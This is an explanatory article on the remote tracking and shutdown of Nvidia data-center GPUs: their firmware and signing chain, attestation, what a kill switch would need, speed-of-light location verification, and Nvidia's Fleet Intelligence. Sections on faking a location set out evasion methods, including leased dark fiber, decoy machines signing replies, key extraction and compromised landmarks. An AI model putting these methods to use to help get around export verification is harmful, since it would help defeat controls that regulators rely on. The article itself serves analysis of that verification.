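# Can data-center GPUs be tracked or shut down remotely?

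## What is inside a data-center GPU, and who controls the code it runs?

A data-center GPU (graphics processing unit) is a processor that carries out a very large number of calculations at once. Companies train and run most large AI models on these chips, usually with several in each server. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and US export controls restrict the sale of its most advanced chips to China.

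Some of those chips reach China anyway. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes the committee chairman's list of suspected routes: smuggling, intermediaries in third countries, and remote access, in which Chinese developers use American chips in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. Huang had by then admitted to Congress that some Nvidia chips ended up in China (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026). The Chip Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). Chinese officials have their own worry about the chips, and in 2025 a regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025).

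Both worries are about the code that runs on and around the chip. The owner can read and replace some of that code, but only Nvidia can do so for much of it.

### From power-on to a running job

A GPU server is several computers in one case. The table lists the parts that matter for remote control, roughly in the order they start. Firmware here means software that runs on the small processors inside a chip or circuit board and controls the hardware directly. A driver is software on the host computer that lets the operating system use the GPU.

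| Part | What it controls | Who writes its code | Can outsiders read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management controller | Server power, monitoring, firmware updates | Server makers and their suppliers | Mostly not |
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | The first security checks inside the GPU | Nvidia | No |
| Host processor | Programs, storage, network | Board suppliers (start-up firmware); usually the Linux community (operating system) | Linux yes, start-up firmware mostly not |
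| Nvidia kernel driver | The operating system's access to the GPU | Nvidia | Yes, in its open version |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | GPU set-up and resource management | Nvidia | No |
| Security processor (SEC2) and power controller (PMU) | Keys and protected data; power management | Nvidia | No |
| CUDA and the rest of the user-mode software | Turning programs into work for the GPU | Nvidia | Mostly not |

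The management controller, usually called a BMC (baseboard management controller), runs whenever the server has mains power, even while the main processor is off. It has its own processor and network connection, so an administrator can log in remotely to read temperatures, install firmware, and cut or restore the server's power. Nvidia's release notes for its eight-GPU DGX H100 server also list GPU energy readings and "remote media", which lets an administrator attach a disk image over the network.

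New GPU firmware can also arrive by this route. The procedure in Nvidia's *Firmware Update Steps* sends a package to the BMC's network address and updates every component of the GPU tray in parallel. Larger systems often have another controller, the HMC, on the board that holds the GPUs. According to Lenovo's instructions for one such machine, an HMC update automatically includes new processor and GPU firmware. Dell's support article *PowerEdge* describes updating Nvidia's H100 board through Dell's own controller, the iDRAC.

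The BMC is powerful, and Nvidia often does not write its code. Nvidia's security researchers point out that even the company's own servers use BMC components from outside vendors. They warn that an intruder who takes over a BMC gains a lasting foothold in every system it controls, often one that is difficult or impossible to detect.

The host processor is an ordinary server chip, typically from Intel or AMD. It runs its own start-up firmware, then an operating system, and controls the disks and the main network connection. The GPU receives its programs and data from the host over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its add-in devices.

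In normal use, whoever administers the host also has broad access to the GPU's control registers, the small memory locations that hold its settings. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) read all of the roughly four million positions in the register space of an H100, the main chip of Nvidia's Hopper generation, and 7.94% returned values. When they switched on confidential computing, a mode that hides the data on the GPU from the server's administrators, the share fell to 0.02%, or 1,042 positions. Nvidia publishes no specification of the registers, and the researchers asked the company to explain what the exposed ones are for.

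Meanwhile, on Hopper and its successor, Blackwell, the GPU's FSP starts running as soon as the chip has power, without waiting for the host, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. The FSP has finished booting by the time the driver loads. The driver then sends it one message with the location of the next piece of firmware and the material needed to check it. If the check succeeds, the FSP starts that firmware, which checks and loads the GSP's main program.

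The GSP is the closest thing a GPU has to its own operating system. It sets up the chip, manages its resources, and communicates only with the kernel driver on the host. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command in the traffic between the GSP and the driver.

Other controllers sit beside it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes a family of small cores that handle security tasks, initialization and power management in Ampere (Hopper's predecessor) and earlier chips. Code on these cores runs at one of several privilege levels, and code at the highest level can reach almost everything on the chip. One of these cores, SEC2, has since become central to confidential computing.

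Public accounts of SEC2's role in secure boot do not quite agree. The Linux kernel documentation does not include SEC2 in the secure boot of Hopper or Blackwell. Gu and colleagues cite an Nvidia engineer's statement that the chain of checks continues from the GSP to SEC2, and they found signs in the driver that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell. The accounts may differ partly because they stop at different points. But Nvidia documents so little that even specialists who work with the driver's source code have to infer the order in which the chip's main controllers start.

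After the chip starts, a user's job reaches it through CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. CUDA software on the host computer turns the program into commands and writes them to memory. The GPU fetches the commands, and its arithmetic units perform the calculations.

### An open driver over closed firmware

For years Nvidia shipped its Linux driver only as a compiled binary. It now publishes the source code of the driver's kernel modules, the part that runs with the operating system's full privileges, under the MIT and GPLv2 open-source licences. According to Nvidia's driver notes, Blackwell and later chips work only with this open version. A GPU's owner can read, change and compile the source code.

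Much of Nvidia's driver software stays closed even if the owner installs the open kernel modules. The user-mode software is the same with either the open or closed modules, and most of it is closed. The open modules also use the same GPU firmware as the closed ones, and all the pieces must come from the same release, as Nvidia explained when it introduced the open modules. That firmware is part of the driver, which Nvidia split into a portion for the host processor and a portion for the GSP, according to the company's note in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*. Outsiders can read the host's portion, but the GSP's portion comes as binary files.

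Access to the kernel driver's source code helps owners considerably. Gu and colleagues added their own monitoring code to the driver and recorded the traffic between the host and the GSP, which would have been far harder with a closed driver. Anyone could also search the source for a function that reports a chip's location or refuses to start the chip after a certain date. They cannot search the code that runs on the GPU itself. They can see which commands go in and what comes back, but cannot read the program that determines the response.

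GSP firmware comes with the driver, and GPUs that support it use it by default, according to Nvidia's *Chapter 27. GSP Firmware*. Each driver update can therefore replace much of the code that manages the chip, but the owner decides when to install the update.

### Signed firmware, fuses and the root of trust

An owner cannot simply replace the GSP's firmware with their own, because the GPU runs only signed firmware, meaning firmware with a valid cryptographic signature from the manufacturer.

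On Hopper and Blackwell, the check uses the SHA-384 hash and RSA signatures with a key of about 3,000 bits. The hash reduces the firmware file to a number h that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. Apart from some padding, the signature is s = h^d mod N, which Nvidia computes using a secret number d. The chip computes s^e mod N, where e and N are public, and accepts the firmware if the result equals h. Because the chip needs no secret for this check, an owner who took it apart and read out every number the check uses still could not sign new firmware.

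The chip must also accept only a trusted party's N, or anybody could send their own key along with their own firmware. Designers therefore fix the starting point of the checks in hardware. The FSP's first instructions are stored in read-only memory inside the GPU, which nobody can rewrite after manufacture. Engineers call this starting point a hardware root of trust. It checks the next program, which checks the one after that. Some boards add an external root of trust, a Microchip controller that checks the FSP's firmware a second time.

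GPUs also contain fuses, tiny on-chip elements that the manufacturer can set once and nobody can reset, so they are suited to storing keys or permanently disabling a feature. Nvidia burns a unique device key into each GPU's fuses during manufacture, and Gu and colleagues conclude that only SEC2 can read that key.

The Linux kernel documentation describes configuration "knobs" for settings that owners may want to change. Software can read or alter them through the FSP without a firmware update. Each knob has a value for the current session and a stored value that applies from the next boot. The documented examples control ordinary features, such as memory error correction and confidential computing, and none is an off-switch. But they show that a stored setting can change what a GPU does the next time it starts.

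A signature check alone does not stop someone from reinstalling old firmware with a known flaw. If Nvidia signs version 5 of some firmware, finds a flaw in it and ships version 6, version 5 still has a valid signature, so someone who wanted to exploit the flaw could reinstall it. The usual remedy is a version floor. The chip stores the lowest version number it will accept, in fuses or in a counter that can only go up, and rejects anything lower. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes such one-way counters among the components of possible hardware controls. The Linux kernel's description of the Hopper boot covers the signature check but no version floor, so the public evidence on how strictly Nvidia's chips refuse old firmware is weaker than the evidence on signing. Even with a version floor, an owner who never installs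 version 6 can normally keep running version 5, because the floor rises only when somebody raises it.

Signing keeps out firmware that a thief or a foreign agency has altered. But if Nvidia's own firmware contained a function the owner objected to, the owner could not remove it without defeating the signature check.

### How a GPU proves what it is

The same keys let a GPU prove its identity to a remote computer, along with which firmware it is running. The GPU does this by sending a signed statement called an attestation.

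When an H100 boots, it derives an attestation key from a secret held in its fuses and measurements of the firmware it has loaded. The device key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and further certificates link that one to a certificate that Nvidia issued to itself and that the verifier already holds. The verifier checks this chain and queries an Nvidia service to see whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. It then requests a report containing 64 records, each with a hash of a piece of firmware or configuration. The chip signs the report with the attestation key, and the verifier compares the hashes with reference values that Nvidia publishes. Blackwell chips use the same procedure, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*.

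Intel runs an attestation service that covers Nvidia GPUs. Its sample result (Intel, 2026) lists the chip's model and unique number, the driver and firmware versions, whether secure boot is on, and a random number that shows the result is fresh. It has no field for the chip's location. The evidence must pass through the Nvidia driver on the server that holds the GPU, so an owner can refuse attestation by not running the software.

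A successful attestation shows that a genuine Nvidia chip is running the firmware Nvidia meant it to run. That is the right assurance for a customer worried about a hacked cloud provider, but it offers very little to one worried about Nvidia itself, because official firmware with a hidden function would still match the reference values exactly.

A failed attestation does not by itself stop a GPU from working. Nvidia can revoke a chip's certificate, and other people's software may then withhold confidential data from that chip, but whoever has the machine can still run computations on it.

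### How a GPU reaches the outside world

A data-center GPU has no radio or satellite receiver, so it cannot pick up a GPS signal or join a mobile network. It normally communicates with the outside world only through its server.

A GPU has two main routes through the server to the network. One runs over PCIe to the driver and then through the host's network connection. The other runs through the management controller, which owners can overlook because it works while the operating system is off. Fast links also connect GPUs to one another, and network cards can move data straight into GPU memory, but these are also part of the owner's installation. The owner can put a firewall on any of these paths or air-gap the whole site by disconnecting it from outside networks. Large operators commonly keep their management controllers on a separate internal network to restrict outside access.

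Both a command from abroad and a report of the chip's position therefore have to pass through equipment that belongs to the person the command is aimed at.

### What a remote shutdown needs

A "kill switch" is any function that lets someone other than the owner stop a chip from working. A working remote shutdown has four separate requirements, which discussions of kill switches tend to treat as one.

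Shutting down a GPU remotely requires something that can stop the chip, and there are several candidates. The management controller can cut the power, the driver can fail to load, and firmware could in principle leave the GPU uninitialized or keep its clock speed low.

A shutdown needs a trigger, which could be a command sent over the network, a software update, a date, or a count of operations. A chip can also shut down without being sent anything, if it needs a new permission every month and is fail-closed, meaning that it stops when the permission is missing. This matters a great deal for air-gapped sites, which a network command could not reach.

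A remote shutdown command works only if the chip, or the part of the server that stops it, recognizes the command as authorized. A management controller accepts commands from anyone with the administrator's password, normally the owner. GPU firmware accepts code signed by Nvidia. A government trying to shut down a smuggled chip would have neither the password nor Nvidia's signing key, so it would need the owner's credentials, Nvidia's cooperation, or a security flaw that let it bypass the authorization check.

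Most of the difficulty is that the shutdown must also work against an owner who wants to keep the chip running. The owner can block the network, stay on an old driver, replace the management controller's firmware on some servers, or open the case. Existing GPU security is of limited help because it was designed for a different purpose. Nvidia's confidential computing is designed to protect the secrecy and integrity of someone else's data, even when a hostile person controls the server and may try to load altered firmware or unplug the GPU. It does not try to keep the service available, since anyone who controls the host can halt the work at will. The signature check is the main part of the existing design that would also help force a shutdown on an unwilling owner.

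### Four kinds of control

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about whether GPUs have a "kill switch", because the phrase can refer to arrangements that differ greatly in who owns them and how open they are.

The least controversial remote functions are disclosed and under the owner's control, such as powering off a server through its management controller. Another example is optional monitoring software, which Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* defends because it works with the user's knowledge and consent.

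A function can also be disclosed to the buyer but controlled by someone else, so that the buyer cannot overrule it. An operating licence issued by a regulator would be an example. It is a signed, expiring permission without which a chip stops or slows down. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, intends to propose licences to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America. In its statement, Nvidia rejects hardware controls that the user has no power over and calls them permanent flaws.

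A latent capability is one that nobody has built, although the parts needed to build it are already in place. O'Gara and colleagues observe that some hardware controls may need no new chip design, only changes to firmware or drivers that use features such as secure boot. Nvidia has a latent capability because it is the only company that can sign firmware for its GPUs. This gives it some power over chips it has sold, but it is not a kill switch, because firmware that shuts down the chips may not exist and the owner would still have to install it.

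A hidden backdoor is a means of access or control that the owner was not told about and cannot turn off. The Chinese accusation against Nvidia is of a hidden backdoor, which the company flatly denies. Examining the hardware alone cannot show whether a backdoor exists, because a latent capability and a hidden backdoor could use the same processors and signing key. The difference would be in the firmware, which outsiders cannot read.

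## How can a chip's location be worked out from signal timing?

A GPU cannot find its own position, but a government that wanted to track exported chips could require a satellite receiver beside each server, or look up the server's network address. Either method would work with an honest owner, but a smuggler controls the building, the server and the network connection, and can cheaply fake the location that either one gives. The time a chip takes to reply to an outside computer is harder to fake, because a signal needs a minimum time to cover a given distance.

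### Why GPS and network addresses are weak evidence

A GPS receiver compares faint signals from several satellites and can fix its position to within about 3 meters in good conditions. The signals often cannot get through a data center's walls (AI Frontiers, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025), so the owner would have to install an antenna outside. Civilian GPS is also unencrypted, and a nearby transmitter can imitate the satellites. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites one group that built a working GPS spoofer for about $200. Another group used fake signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course while the ship's instruments showed nothing wrong.

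Network addresses are also an unreliable guide to a chip's location. Databases match most internet addresses to a country, but an owner can send traffic through a proxy or a virtual private network, so that outsiders see only the intermediary's address. The computer scientist Paul van Oorschot of Carleton University and his co-authors observe that the designers of existing methods for locating internet users did not have adversaries in mind.

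In both cases the verifier depends on information that the owner supplies. With delay-based verification, the verifier takes the measurement.

### From a signed reply to a distance

The method relies on landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. A landmark limits how far away a chip can be by timing its reply:

1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before, and notes the time.
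2. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark notes when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the chip's certificate.
4. The landmark converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

The owner cannot prepare the reply in advance because nobody can predict the number, and no other computer can sign the reply without the chip's key. Recent Nvidia data-center chips already hold suitable keys for attestation, but they would need new firmware or software to handle the exchange with the landmarks.

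The distance limit follows from the speed of light. If the round trip takes time t and light travels at speed c, the signal covered at most c·t in total. Half of that was the outward journey, so the distance d to the chip satisfies

d ≤ c·t/2

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber.

Suppose a company says that its chips are in Singapore, and a landmark there receives a signed reply from one of them after 4 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so the chip is at most 300 × 4/2 = 600 km away, or about 400 km if the signal traveled through fiber. The reply can't have come from Shenzhen, some 2,600 km away, because the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds. It could have come from Kuala Lumpur, which is only about 300 km away.

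A slow reply proves much less about the chip's location, because a poor connection can also cause the delay. If the answer takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen or across the street from the landmark.

IAPS tried the calculation on real ping times, using the speed of signals in fiber. A signal between data centers in Tokyo and Osaka took 4.665 milliseconds one way, which puts a Tokyo chip within 933 km of an Osaka landmark and therefore outside China. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which allows a distance of up to 4,848 km, so a regulator could not rule out China and would have a reason to investigate.

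If the signal is assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the Tokyo chip could be almost 1,400 km from Osaka, a circle that includes part of the Chinese mainland. Only the vacuum speed is a true physical limit, since radio and laser links through air or space can be faster than fiber. But using it makes the test so strict that many chips would fail even though they are where they should be. After some experiments with real ping times, IAPS suspects this could happen in more than half of cases.

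### The chip's own response time

The time the landmark measures includes the time the chip takes to compute its signature. If signing takes 20 milliseconds, a chip right beside the landmark would answer after 20 milliseconds, and the formula would show only that it is within 3,000 km. That limit would be correct but too loose to tell Singapore from Shenzhen.

The landmark could subtract the 20 milliseconds of signing time if the chip can never sign faster. Each millisecond that the verifier cannot account for could hide up to 150 km of distance, assuming the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. An owner who found a way to sign in 10 milliseconds could therefore hide up to 1,500 km, so the signing time needs to be both short and predictable. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes the same problem for its proposed alternative to a signature,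 a test that identifies a GPU by its physical quirks. An adversary could use irregular timing to hide distance, or overclock the chip to finish the test faster.

The timed reply must also come from the GPU itself. A GPU is not built to run an internet connection, so in the scheme set out in a later implementation outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the server's CPU handles the exchange. The CPU may only pass on messages that the GPU has signed, and must never have access to the GPU's key. If the landmark instead timed ordinary pings, which the CPU could answer alone, the timing would show only where the CPU was, and the GPU might be elsewhere. According to the outline, this deception is harder with newer products that place the CPU and GPU side by side.

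### Why several landmarks help

One landmark can only place a chip somewhere inside a circle. A second landmark adds another circle, and the chip must be where the two overlap. With landmarks in several directions, the overlap can become quite small, although it never shrinks to a point.

Those circles are larger than they need to be because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS traces a packet that traveled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 km apart. It also reports an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away.

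Verifiers can reduce the effect of network congestion by repeating the measurement. Congestion only adds delay, so the fastest reply is the most informative. The implementation outline suggests sending about 20 pings per landmark and keeping the shortest time.

Landmarks can also calibrate themselves by pinging one another over known distances. *GeoFINDR* (2025) describes an early system for locating cloud data that fitted a straight line to such measurements. The implementation outline recommends a curve that gives a maximum distance for each delay, drawn so that about 95% of the observed distances fall below it. Calibration produces smaller, more useful circles, but the limit is now statistical, so a chip with an unusually fast connection can be farther away than the curve allows.

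### How accurate is it in practice?

Alpay and Alpay (2026) report the most informative measurements in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented GPUs from cloud providers and tested whether the machines were where the providers claimed. All their distance calculations use the speed of light in fiber.

In a crude first attempt, a machine said to be in Sofia measured its delay to 30 reference points, and the smallest resulting circle of possible locations had a radius of 3,168 km. This ruled out distant cities such as Singapore and New York, but not Reykjavik.

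For a rented B200, a Blackwell chip, the researchers reversed the direction and had 169 probes around the world contact the machine. The probes belong to RIPE Atlas, a public network for measuring the internet. One probe reported a physically impossible time, probably because its registered location was wrong, and the researchers discarded it. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 decoy locations. Much of this precision came from a single nearby probe, which received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, limiting the distance to 79 km. An older V100 had no probe that close, and the researchers could place it only within 270 km of its declared site.

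The experiment located servers rather than GPUs, because the probes timed a routine network reply and the GPU signed nothing during the timed exchange. Alpay and Alpay link the GPU to the server with a separate test that identifies the GPU from tiny differences in its memory timing. The results are good evidence of what network timing can achieve with a cooperative machine, but weaker evidence that it would work against an owner who answers the probes in one place and runs the GPU in another.

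Signed replies have been tested at least once on Nvidia hardware. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100 chips, with landmarks running on Google's Cloud Run service. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, also mention an H100 prototype and call it rudimentary. The demonstration suggests that the method can run on existing chips, but neither account gives the distances or reply times needed to judge its accuracy. Nvidia has since built optional software that can indicate which country a chip is in, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*.

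The implementation outline cites research that located ordinary computers to within about 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks, and with similar precision in the United States using 450. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km). To show that a chip is within 80 km, assuming signals travel at fiber speed, a landmark must receive its reply within 0.8 milliseconds. This accuracy is therefore plausible only where a landmark is in or near the chip's city and has a good connection to it.

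Export enforcement seldom needs that much precision, since accuracy to within a few hundred kilometers is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen. Places near borders are harder. Gdansk in Poland and Kaliningrad in Russia are about 100 km apart, so a landmark in Gdansk could distinguish them only if replies were required in less than a millisecond. For such places, the implementation outline proposes more landmarks or an antenna for digitally signed satellite signals, which Europe's Galileo system offers.

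### What would the landmarks cost?

IAPS's estimates have risen since its 2024 study, which expected several dozen landmark servers to be enough. That study estimated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, and that the whole scheme would cost less than $1 million over several years. Transformer attributes a larger plan to IAPS, with 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, the range Avellar and Grunewald use in their IAPS paper. They add less than $1 million for developing the firmware.

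The difference comes mainly from how much of the world the landmarks must cover, and how densely. The 2024 study placed only a few landmarks on continents far from any restricted country, and more in East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe. Renting servers from cloud companies, as in the H100 demonstration, might also lower the cost.

Transformer cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Even at the highest estimate, a year of landmarks would cost little more than 1% of that. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a US government commission, the Georgetown University researcher Andrew Lohn (2026) accepts that location checks have drawbacks and that there may be ways around them, but thinks the chips are valuable enough to justify some sacrifices.

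So money is probably not the main obstacle. The manufacturer has to supply the firmware, because the chips will not accept anyone else's. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist at the Future of Life Institute and a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he did not think this would be much work for Nvidia. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that it could take as little as six months.

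### Can the owner fake a location?

An owner can delay a reply, for instance by sending it on a detour, but cannot make it arrive sooner than light would. Added delay enlarges the circle of possible locations, and the chip's real position stays inside it. So a chip in Shenzhen can look as though it might be in Europe, but it cannot reply to a landmark in Singapore within 4 milliseconds.

Whether added delay helps a smuggler depends on what the verifier is checking. Many location programs guess the single most likely place, and someone who delays the replies to some landmarks more than others can shift that guess in a chosen direction. IAPS cites a 2010 study in which this moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. An export regulator can check something easier, such as whether the chip's replies prove it is within 400 km of Singapore.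 Added delay can only make a chip fail that test. Delaying every reply would also make the area where the chip could be suspiciously large, perhaps the whole globe.

IAPS recommends a hard time limit for this reason. Honest owners with poor connections will miss the limit too, so the implementation outline compares readings over hours or days and flags only chips with consistently suspicious results.

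Calibrated limits are easier to beat than physical ones. A company can lease "dark fiber", optical cable that nobody is currently using, as a private line. Because the line avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet, replies arrive sooner than the landmark's calibration predicts, and the chip seems closer than it is. IAPS estimates that a private line between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which a large smuggling operation could afford. Signals travel no faster in dark fiber than in any other fiber, so the trick might work across a nearby border, but no leased line could bring Shenzhen within 4 milliseconds of Singapore.

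An attacker could also break into the landmarks, which are ordinary servers, and report false times. IAPS describes research in which control of a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) adds digital signatures to the pings and combines the results in a way that tolerates a large share of dishonest participants. Landmarks inside a restricted country would be the most exposed to attack, but they would also give the most precise measurements there.

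A different weakness appears if the chip does the timing. O'Gara and colleagues mention designs in which a chip works out its own location and restricts itself accordingly. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus explains that inside a private data center, the owner can impersonate the outside servers that the chip is trying to reach, so that they appear to be only a few milliseconds away. He proposes making the servers prove their identity as well.

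### What if another machine signs the reply?

This method assumes that the reply comes from the right chip, but the timing only limits how far away the device that holds the key can be. If an owner extracted the key from a GPU, a decoy computer in Singapore could sign the replies while the GPU ran in Shenzhen, and the timing would be consistent with a GPU in Singapore.

Experts disagree about how likely this is. Petrie points out that Nvidia's key is on the chip, very small and difficult to remove. Tee and Happel reply that Nvidia did not design its confidential computing to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the hardware, and that specialized laboratory equipment could recover the keys. Both may be right, because even if a laboratory can recover a key, each GPU has its own, so a smuggler with 10,000 GPUs would have to repeat the work on each one. A flaw that exposed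 keys through software would be far more serious, because it could affect many chips with little effort.

The decoy could also be a genuine GPU. If the landmark checked only that some H100 had answered, a company could leave one in Singapore and ship the rest to China. The verifier needs to know which chip should be where, so IAPS wants a central registry that lists each chip and its location, as do Avellar and Grunewald.

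Tee and Happel propose identifying GPUs without stored keys. When parts of a chip try to update the same counter at once, small physical differences between GPUs affect the order in which the parts finish. This order can serve as a fingerprint. The verifier records fingerprints for many random inputs before the chip is sold and later asks the chip to reproduce one. In a test on 24 rented H200 GPUs, a single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time.

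But the fingerprint is not yet suitable for measuring distance. Each run took about 2.9 seconds. If that varied by 1%, the uncertainty would be 29 milliseconds, or more than 4,000 km at the speed of light in a vacuum. Tee and Happel also say that researchers still need to test the fingerprints on many more chips and at different temperatures, and to show that nobody can compute one quickly without the GPU.

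### Offline chips and what silence means

Timing works only for chips that are switched on, connected to a network and running the right software. Avellar and Grunewald note that it gives no information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. This is a serious gap, since investigators have found that smugglers typically divert chips during shipping. The first sign of a diversion might be that a chip never starts responding to timing requests.

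Chips in air-gapped data centers would not respond either, and some owners have good security reasons for isolating their machines. Even at connected sites, firewalls normally block the kind of messages that landmarks send, and owners are unlikely to let them through unless a regulator or a contract requires it.

With such a requirement and a registry, a lack of responses becomes useful evidence. One unresponsive chip means little, because it may be broken or waiting for repair. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. If several thousand stopped responding in the same month, hardware failure would not be a credible explanation.

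If chips don't reply, signal timing can't show where they are, so someone would have to investigate. Inspectors can visit, but they can be fooled. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors allege that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro used non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for servers they had already shipped to China. Inspectors would not be fooled by labels if they asked for a signed reply from a running chip. Another option is to pick chips at random and have the owner deliver them to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. That would also work for an air-gapped site, if the owner is willing to take a chip out of service.

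Some designs would also disable a chip that fails to verify its location. An air-gapped machine would then stop working even if its owner had done nothing wrong.

### Who is using the chip?

Timing measurements cannot identify who is using a chip. If a Chinese developer rents GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, timing from a landmark in Kuala Lumpur will correctly place the chips in Malaysia. The implementation outline leaves this case to other enforcement methods. Avellar and Grunewald write that US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access as of July 2026, and they suggest separate checks on who the customers are and how much computing they buy. Those checks rely on company documents and billing records, which a determined customer can falsify or get around with a front company.

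## What tracking of Nvidia chips is already in use or required?

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that customers install on their own servers, shows which GPUs a customer owns and roughly where they are. It began as an optional service, but on November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the US will have to use it. No general US law yet requires exported chips to be trackable, although Congress may pass one before the end of the year.

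### Software the customer installs

Fleet Intelligence consists of an agent, which is a small program that runs on the server's host processor, and a cloud service that Nvidia operates. The agent collects readings from the machine and sends them to the cloud service, and the customer sees the results on a dashboard. Nvidia offers the service free and promotes it mainly as a way to run GPUs efficiently by finding chips that are overheating, failing or idle.

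The customer controls the installation. An administrator downloads the agent and enrolls the machine with a token, which works like a password. The agent sends data to Nvidia only while the machine is enrolled. According to the *Usage* page of Nvidia's manual for the agent, the administrator can stop the agent at any time, or unenroll the machine with one command that deletes the stored credentials.

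The agent sends telemetry, meaning measurements such as temperature, power use, memory errors and the condition of the links between GPUs. It also sends an inventory of the machine, including its processors, their serial numbers, and its driver and firmware versions. Nvidia says the agent collects only data about the machine and its state. Customers can check this by saving a sample of the output or reading the agent's source code, which Nvidia publishes.

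Nvidia also says the agent is read-only, so it cannot change the server's settings. The agent has no off-switch either, so Nvidia could not use it to shut down GPUs even if the service showed that some were in China, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out in December 2025. Outsiders can read the agent's code, so they can test these claims far more easily than any claim about the GPU's own firmware. But the claims cover only the agent and are not evidence about what Nvidia's signed firmware could do.

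### Which chips can prove their identity?

On the newest chips, Fleet Intelligence also uses attestation. Once a day, or whenever the customer asks, the agent sends the GPU's signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail.

For tracking, the signature matters more than the firmware check. Only the real GPU holds the key that signs its measurements, so a pass is good evidence that a genuine chip was running and could exchange messages with Nvidia's service. A serial number in a spreadsheet is weaker evidence because anyone can type one in.

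Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service supports attestation only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. Nvidia's *RPM Installation* confirms that the service can also monitor Hopper chips such as the H100, but without attestation. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, version 1.4 added support for Ampere and Ada Lovelace chips, which the service had previously rejected as unqualified. The service now works with five generations of GPU, but for three of them its inventory relies on what the host's software reports.

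The restriction on Hopper probably comes from how Nvidia built the service, because an H100 can already attest when a customer uses confidential computing. A later version might remove the restriction. Until then, an owner who controls the server could in principle alter the agent to list H100s that are actually somewhere else, and there would be no signatures from the chips to check the list against.

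### Where does the location come from?

Public accounts describe two sources for a chip's location, and they are not equally trustworthy.

The first reports, in December 2025, said the software estimates a chip's location from latency, the delay in communication between the GPU and Nvidia's servers (PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, relaying Reuters). The estimate is supposedly about as accurate as looking up an internet address. That is usually enough to identify a country, but much less precise than timing can be with a landmark server nearby. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the timing method in general is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best.

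Nvidia's manuals describe a simpler label that the customer supplies. Customers can sort their machines into "compute zones", each of which has a location and is meant to represent a region or data center. Customers may use the groups as they see fit, according to Nvidia's *Grouping and Tagging*. The administrator can enter the zone when enrolling a machine, and the agent passes it on. If nobody enters one, the dashboard shows the machine's zone as "Unassigned", according to Nvidia's *Inventory*.

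The service may well use the two sources together, for example by comparing the customer's label with the measured delay, but Nvidia does not explain this in the launch post or the release notes. The notes mention "latency metrics", but these measure how quickly data reaches Nvidia's systems and help engineers find faults. The notes also list a location field for compute zones and a more general location field, without explaining how the service fills in either.

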